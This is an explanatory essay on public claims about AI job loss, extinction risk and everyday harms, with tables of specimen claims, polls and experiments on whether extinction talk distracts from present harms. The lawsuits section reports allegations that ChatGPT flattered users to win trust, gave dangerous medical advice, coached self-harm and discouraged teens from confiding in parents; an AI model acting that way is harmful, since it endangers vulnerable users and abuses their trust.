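# AI job loss and AI extinction in public debate: which claims can be tested

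## What do people claim AI will do to jobs, to human survival and to everyday life?

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) involves three worries: that it will take people's jobs, that it could kill everyone, and that it is already doing harm in everyday use. Each is a general story, or narrative, about what AI will do, and each has opponents who tell a different one. The people telling these stories include the heads of AI companies, bank economists, academics, campaigners and state attorneys general.

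A narrative is hard to check as a whole because it contains many claims, and one claim (a single statement that could be true or false) may be well supported while the next is a guess. One example is the "white-collar bloodbath", a phrase from the headline of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The reporters described a sequence in which AI companies keep improving their models, the US government says little, and most Americans pay little attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders see what they could save by replacing people, and they do it en masse. The reporters marked the steps up to the public's inattention as already happening. The mass replacement is a forecast, which someone can reject while accepting the rest of the story.

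### Jobs

Much of the confusion about jobs comes from treating exposure and job displacement as the same thing. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Job displacement means that workers lose jobs, or never get them, because AI does the work. An occupation can be highly exposed and lose no jobs. Yang reports in *AI会带来失业？* that Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, illustrated this to central bankers with a story about his father, also an economist, who brought a personal computer into the office in 1985. Much of his father's work consisted of feeding punch cards to a mainframe to run regressions, so it looked very exposed to the new machine. He ended up running the regressions at his desk and got more done.

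Amodei warned about displacement, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The article paraphrases him on those figures, but it also quotes him describing a future with cured cancer, fast growth and a balanced budget in which "20% of people don't have jobs". He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, according to Fortune (2026), but by May he was pointing to the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something in total once it becomes cheaper to use. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Amodei's version is that if nine tenths of a job is automated, everyone works on the remaining tenth.

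The investment bank Goldman Sachs gives a more modest estimate. In a note of 22 October 2026, its economist Joseph Briggs assumed that AI eventually raises productivity in rich countries by 15%. He estimated that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, noticed that Briggs had changed his wording. In June he had given much the same figure, about 15 million workers over a decade, but described them as "reallocated to new positions". By October he was calling them "displaced". The two descriptions are compatible, since a displaced worker may find another job within weeks, but they give readers very different impressions.

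Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is one of the optimists. He argues that AI automates tasks, and that a job is a purpose served by many tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports his reasoning in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*. If AI reads scans faster, a hospital can admit more of the patients now waiting, so it needs more nurses and radiologists. Huang expects the same in software, because companies have far more ideas than programmers to build them. He accepts that some jobs will disappear altogether.

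Huang's claim goes well beyond the common view that AI will create about as many jobs as it destroys. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026), he also called it "complete nonsense" that AI could destroy half of American jobs. Amodei described a much smaller loss, limited to entry-level white-collar work, so he and Huang could both be right. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicts a labour shortage. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, makes a milder claim in IANS's *AI will create jobs, says Fed chief Warsh* (2026), that AI will cause disruption in the short term but lead to more jobs in the end.

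### Human survival

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Existential risk also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Speakers switch between the two, sometimes within a sentence.

Claims that AI could cause human extinction usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad ways AI could lead to catastrophe. People might use very powerful AI to make weapons, or they might lose control of the AI, perhaps after it has helped build stronger versions faster than anyone can understand them.

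The worry reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when a one-sentence statement called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. The statement gave no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could all sign it.

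More than three years later, some of the people building these systems were blunter. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote on X that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at above 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, wrote that concern generally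 rises with seniority.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, summarized the posts as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's post, but Hubinger's ten-year timeframe extends to 2036.

Hubinger's figure is an example of what insiders call p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. His is more precise than most because he specified the death of all humans and a time period, while many people who quote a p(doom) specify neither. Scribner's collection runs from 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei falls in between at 10% to 25%, but his number is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not be extinction, so it does not measure the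 same thing as Hubinger's. Hinton says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the strongest position. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) summarizes their book's core claim as that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The full thesis, quoted in Lawfare, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone will die.

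### Everyday life

Everyday harms are those that people already report from AI in use, such as fraud, biased decisions, bad advice and dependence on chatbots. Claims about these harms mostly concern the present, and many now come from court cases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026. He accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

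Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts and under consumer protection law: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegation that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have said to it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, describes the theory that links the complaints, which is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

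The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a sceptical account of AI's effects on jobs and human survival. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both changed a great deal. They oppose both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because both treat it as something like a separate species. Narayanan compares AI's effect on jobs to that of cranes, which carry the steel for skyscrapers that people still build.

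### Eight specimen claims

The eight statements below, the specimen claims, come from these narratives and from their opponents. Quotation marks enclose the exact words.

| | Claim | Speaker | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", with unemployment at 10–20%, in one to five years | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (in the reporters' paraphrase) | 28 May 2025 | Axios |
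| 2 | Up to 9% of workers could be "displaced during the AI transition" | Joseph Briggs, Goldman Sachs | 22 October 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| 3 | "AI is creating an enormous number of jobs, not taking it away" | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 24 July 2026 | Axios |
| 4 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Center for AI Safety and signatories | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety |
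| 5 | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (that AI kills all humans) | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | VandeHei and Allen |
| 6 | If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | September 2025 | Lawfare |
| 7 | "AI is normal technology" | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | 15 April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
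| 8 | "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice" | Brenna Bird, attorney general of Iowa | 14 October 2026 | *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* |

Nearly all of these claims mix fact, forecast, cause and value, though most look like simple statements. Amodei's is a forecast, softened by "could", and also a causal claim that AI will remove the jobs, so a rise in unemployment from an ordinary recession would not confirm it. He added a value judgement, that AI companies have a duty to tell the public what is coming. Briggs's 9% is conditional on his assumption about productivity. Huang's claim that AI "is creating" jobs is a factual and causal claim about the present, although much of his argument for it concerns what employers will do later.

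The 2023 sentence makes a value claim about what "should" be a priority. It also assumes a factual claim, that the risk is large enough to rank with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a billion would have little reason to sign, but people who put it at 1% and at 50% could both sign. Hubinger's number is the closest of the eight to a plain forecast, though the post containing it also makes factual claims about the present, namely what his colleagues believe and what plans Anthropic lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim about cause and effect, without giving a date by which anyone will build the AI in question.

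Narayanan and Kapoor present their statement as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader might accept the description but doubt the prediction. The attorneys general rely on several claims that must all be true. What ChatGPT told its users and what OpenAI said about its safety are matters of record. Whether the chatbot's words caused anyone's injury is a causal question, and what a company owes its customers is a matter of law and values.

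### Who makes these claims, and what they stand to gain

Everyone quoted here has something at stake. That is a reason to check a claim, and it does not make the claim false.

Warnings of mass job loss and extinction often come from people who sell AI. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the biggest firms. Amodei has answered this criticism by asking sceptics to consider what happens if the warnings are right. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from each use of their models, and noted that this was against his own economic interest. Coxon gave up a job to speak out, and insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt.

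The commercial motive can also lead AI companies to play down job losses. Gioino (2026), in *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*, observes that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, retreated from their job warnings before their companies' stock market listings. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. If the motive to sell AI can explain the warnings and the reassurances equally well, it doesn't help much in deciding which to believe.

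The optimists about jobs have incentives too. Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, and public fear of unemployment is bad for its customers' plans. Bezos co-founded an AI company, Prometheus, which has raised $12 billion, and he was promoting it at the same Paris conference where he predicted the labour shortage. That month, half of Americans told pollsters they feared someone in their household could lose a job because of AI. Goldman's economists write for investors, who want a number to plan around. Warsh, like any central banker, has a reason to sound calm because his words move markets.

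The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are devoted to the danger of human extinction from AI, and would lose much of their purpose if people stopped believing in it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also argue that the danger is real, had a book to sell. Their opponent Narayanan has one too, or soon will, since he describes his thesis as a "paper and book project" in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. He also has a reputation to protect as a scholar known for doubting AI hype. Other sceptics work on AI themselves, which gives them an obvious reason to want the case for doom to fail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their attack on Yudkowsky and Soares, by reporting that critics say their own work "will destroy the world".

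State attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular technology company on behalf of children is good politics. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. The suits can also bring in money. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety, and Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the new suits seek financial penalties along with court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI, which also faces dozens of private suits, says it would prefer policies that apply to the entire industry.

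## How does public attention move between the three worries?

In the 2010s, public worry about AI was mostly about automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Extinction was largely a specialist subject until 2023. That spring, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. By the time the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, politicians had discussed the danger in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*.

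Public attention returned to job loss in May 2025, when Amodei warned about white-collar work, and stayed there into 2026. It shifted back to extinction after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Two weeks later, Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that anyone reading the headlines could be forgiven for thinking AI was about to wipe out humanity.

A list of famous events is weak evidence about attention, because a letter can make news for a week without changing what newspapers print for the rest of the year. Counting articles would be better. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI in 2023. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites their study for the claim that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But a study from 2023 can't show whether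 stories about jobs pushed out stories about extinction in 2025, or whether the reverse happened a year later.

Web searches suggest that the extinction warnings of 2023 made less impression on the public than on politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. So an everyday harm prompted people to look up regulation while AI executives were mostly talking about jobs.

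Overall concern also doesn't follow the headlines closely. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share saying yes jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The jump followed both the arrival of ChatGPT and the extinction letters, and the poll can't separate their possible effects. The figure has barely moved since then (51%, 50%, then 52% in June 2026), although public debate shifted from extinction to jobs. The change since 2024 has been among adults under 30, whose concern rose from 39% that year to 55% in 2026.

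### What the 2026 polls asked

Polls about jobs agree fairly well. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 and asked what AI would lead to in the United States over the next 20 years. Fewer jobs was the answer of 71%, up from 64% two years earlier, while 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were unsure. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Job losses should be less likely within ten years than within 20, yet a larger share expected them in the Gallup poll. Different samples may explain that, but it also suggests that people are not answering with a timetable in mind.

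People are far more likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities than to worry about their own jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March. It found that 70% thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities for people, up from 56% in April 2025. Among those with jobs, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

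Poll results on human survival depend heavily on the question asked. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the magazine's poll of registered voters. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that Public First ran for Politico a few days after the September warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the subject again in a second survey at the end of that month. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* reports on the survey with the largest sample, which YouGov ran for Anthropic.

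| What the pollsters asked | Result | Who answered | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | US adults | Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate: 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate | 2,064 US adults | 13–15 September 2026 | Anadolu Agency |
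| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument |
| Which possible harms from AI worry you? | 27% a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the lowest of the fears offered | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over | November–December 2025 | The Decoder |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% AI | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument |

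*The questions are paraphrases.*

Someone could report almost any level of public alarm by choosing which row to cite. The 73% comes from a question about concern rather than belief, and its wording contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially". A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned. In Politico's poll, "almost certain" may mean only near-certainty that AI *could* destroy humanity, not that it will.

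"Likely" seems firmer, since in ordinary speech it means more probable than not, but it has no number attached, and a respondent given no date may be thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years. Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%, could consistently tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is significant and tell The Argument's that extinction is not likely. One of the two polls might then count him as unworried, although he is among the most worried people in the debate. These percentages therefore can't be turned into an average p(doom).

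The 27% in June and the 63% in September came from different people answering different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that Coxon and his colleagues frightened the country. A safer comparison uses a question that Quinnipiac University Poll asked twice. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the release of 30 September, after three weeks of extinction news, 53% said so. A question about daily life could miss a rise in fear about survival, but the responses show no sign of a general panic.

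Calling extinction likely may commit a voter to little. According to The Argument's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. They are roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who gave AI that priority. Most of the voters who rank AI that high therefore don't expect extinction.

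Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see an effect in their own lives. That may be right, but the poll results would look the same if many respondents expected extinction only far in the future, or said "likely" to express a general dislike of AI.

In most of these questions, the pollster names a danger and the respondent reacts to it. An open question lets people raise a subject themselves. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, unprompted, its respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When asked about specific effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. AI might worsen two of the higher-ranked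 problems, unemployment and mental health, so people who ranked AI low may still care about its effects.

Even among prompted questions, the order of people's fears depends on what the pollster puts on the list. In Anthropic's survey, job loss came first at 64%, ahead of losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll that asked whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life; 63% of voters said it hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts jobs. Chapman University's annual survey asks about AI alongside all other kinds of fear. *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, though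 still in the top 25. Chapman's results were published on 20 October but can't reflect the September warnings, because people answered the survey in the spring.

People give high priority to several worries at once when a poll lets them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Quinnipiac University Poll instead made people choose which of two dangers that call for different precautions concerned them more. Of those surveyed, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

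The wording also affects party differences. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey conducted on 18–21 September, reports a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

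### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who write about AI's everyday harms believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it lends itself to vivid stories, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a House of Lords report which warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

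The September 2026 warnings drew new criticism. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news outlet Semafor on 11 September, argued that blindly believing people who say AI could kill us means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. Three days later, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) made the more political objection that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

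Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds a milder view. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. If all the panic goes to "it's going to kill us all", he said, people won't be able to talk about anything else. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and more thought given to AI's promise in tutoring and health care.

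Albergotti's claim is about what people notice once they believe the warnings, Mollick's is about room in the public conversation, and Lennard's is partly about who profits. The harms called "present" have also changed. *Nature*'s editors contrasted extinction with actual risks, but much of what Mollick and Albergotti fear about jobs and the economy is still a forecast, so on that point they are asking for one prediction to get more attention than another.

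### The experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on readers. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that no group's headlines would sound more sensational than another's.

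Participants in February then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give lower ratings to immediate harms.

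| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
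| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Adjusting for multiple tests matters here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect at all, three or four of the 69 would still be expected to appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

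The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harms rose and one fell. The extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms by a statistically significant amount in February, but the effect was weaker in June. Perhaps bad news about AI makes every bad outcome seem more plausible.

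The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which is the study's best evidence for distraction and narrowly misses the 5% threshold after adjustment. But the rating rose slightly in the June experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement about a kind of harm instead of one picked at random. The unadjusted P value for that rise, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The June data are therefore consistent with a small distraction effect, but not with one as large as in May. It's also debatable whether a lower "impact" rating is distraction at all. Someone who has just read about human extinction may rate the impact of a biased hiring decision lower by comparison and still want it stopped.

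In every group in June, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi write in their title and introduction that extinction narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, but at the end of their results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

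These experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for fraud or job loss. But participants rated immediate harms that were listed for them, whereas Mollick's complaint is about what people raise unprompted. Someone who has thought only about extinction all week can still rate job loss as a serious problem when a researcher brings it up. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of the coverage in September 2026.

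More importantly, effects on readers' concern may differ from effects on newspaper space, funding or legislation. Readers can worry about two things at once, but front pages, legislative committees' time and foundation budgets are fixed. An editor who gives a page to Coxon's resignation must leave something else out. But news about extinction might also lead editors to assign more reporters to AI in general, so everyday harms could get more coverage in total even if their share of it fell. Testing this would require counting stories about AI fraud or biased decisions in the same newspapers before and after 8 September 2026, and making similar counts of grants, hearings and bills.

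Eight states sued OpenAI over everyday harms five weeks after Coxon resigned. Lawyers had probably been preparing those cases for months, so the timing shows only that news about extinction risk didn't stop the lawsuits.

The public may be the wrong group to test for distraction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues that voters give low priority. Only 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, so if that research is right, the distraction that matters would be among legislators, editors and funders. Hoes and Gilardi, however, recruited their participants through an online panel.

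### Which warnings move people to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

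Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The wording of individual messages also mattered. Each theme had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's overall score. A different set of messages about extinction might therefore have scored better.

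This method ranks messages, so it can show that people chose others over a message about extinction, but not that the extinction message has no effect. Nobody checked whether respondents went on to sign or write anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

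The authors work on advocacy and communication at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is openly about how to mobilise the public. They believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to lose. They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any experience comparable to an AI takeover, but the message test doesn't check any of these explanations. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and to use the resulting public demand to win rules that also reduce the most severe risks.

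## What makes a claim about the future testable?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known answer, that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called this property falsifiability. A single black swan, for example, refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. He complained that Marxists had once made real predictions, then added new hypotheses to save the theory when those predictions failed.

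Agreeing on the test beforehand is good advice for arguments about AI, but falsifiability fits forecasts badly because most honest forecasts are probabilities. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, his estimate won't have been refuted, because a single outcome can't refute any probability between 0 and 1. Popper conceded in the 1930s that probability statements can't be strictly falsified.

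People often judge forecasts as if a single outcome could prove a probability wrong. The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. The court upheld the law, and a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong, although it had given that outcome a 25% chance. YouGov's *How likely is likely?* asked people about a tennis player who won after a model had given them a 49% chance, and 21% said the model must have been incorrect. When the model had given the winner only a 1% chance, the share saying this was 49%.

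One result can be evidence against a probability, though it can't refute it. How strong that evidence is depends on the rival forecast. If one model gave the eventual winner a 1% chance and another gave 50%, the win favours the second model by fifty to one. If the first model had given 49%, the win would be almost no evidence about which was better.

Popper had another objection, specific to predictions about society. Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and its course depends on discoveries that nobody can predict without already having made them. This is a difficulty for AI forecasts, because so much depends on research still to be done.

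People can forecast world events with some skill, though not with certainty. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran on world events. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that its best forecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead. So some people can forecast events a year or so ahead better than others, but the result is much weaker evidence about anyone's ability to forecast five or ten years ahead.

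### What forecasters ask for instead

Forecasters want a claim to name an event, a date, a data source that will settle whether the event happened, and a probability. Tetlock checks the wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without first asking what it means. "Will AI devastate the job market?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what counts as devastation. "Will US unemployment be at least 10% in May 2030?" nearly passes, though the clairvoyant might still ask which measure of unemployment to use.

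A question's resolution criteria are the written rule that answers such queries in advance. They are harder to write than they look. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question for which an arbiter had to settle a dispute over what a "restaurant" is and what it means to "regularly sell" something. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a leading forecasting site, has had to annul about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues used AI to write their own questions, and a human checker annulled three out of a sample of 100. In all three cases the data source had failed to supply the figure, once because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

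Making a question more precise can make it less relevant, which Tetlock describes as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable. Forecasters in a tournament can predict Spanish bond yields on a given date, but those yields are only limited evidence about the eurozone. AI forecasting has had the same problem. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) noted in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the most common target of past forecasts was machine intelligence in general, for which no measure existed. Chess programs, by contrast, have numerical ratings that anyone can plot against time.

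### How to score a probability

One outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so judging it requires a long record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Bosse and colleagues point out that we learn only whether each event happened, so telling a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one takes many questions. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), it takes about 180 independent questions, and nobody has made that many independent, dated predictions about mass unemployment from AI.

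A good forecaster must be calibrated and must also discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. About 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve as yes, so someone who answered "30%" every time would be almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

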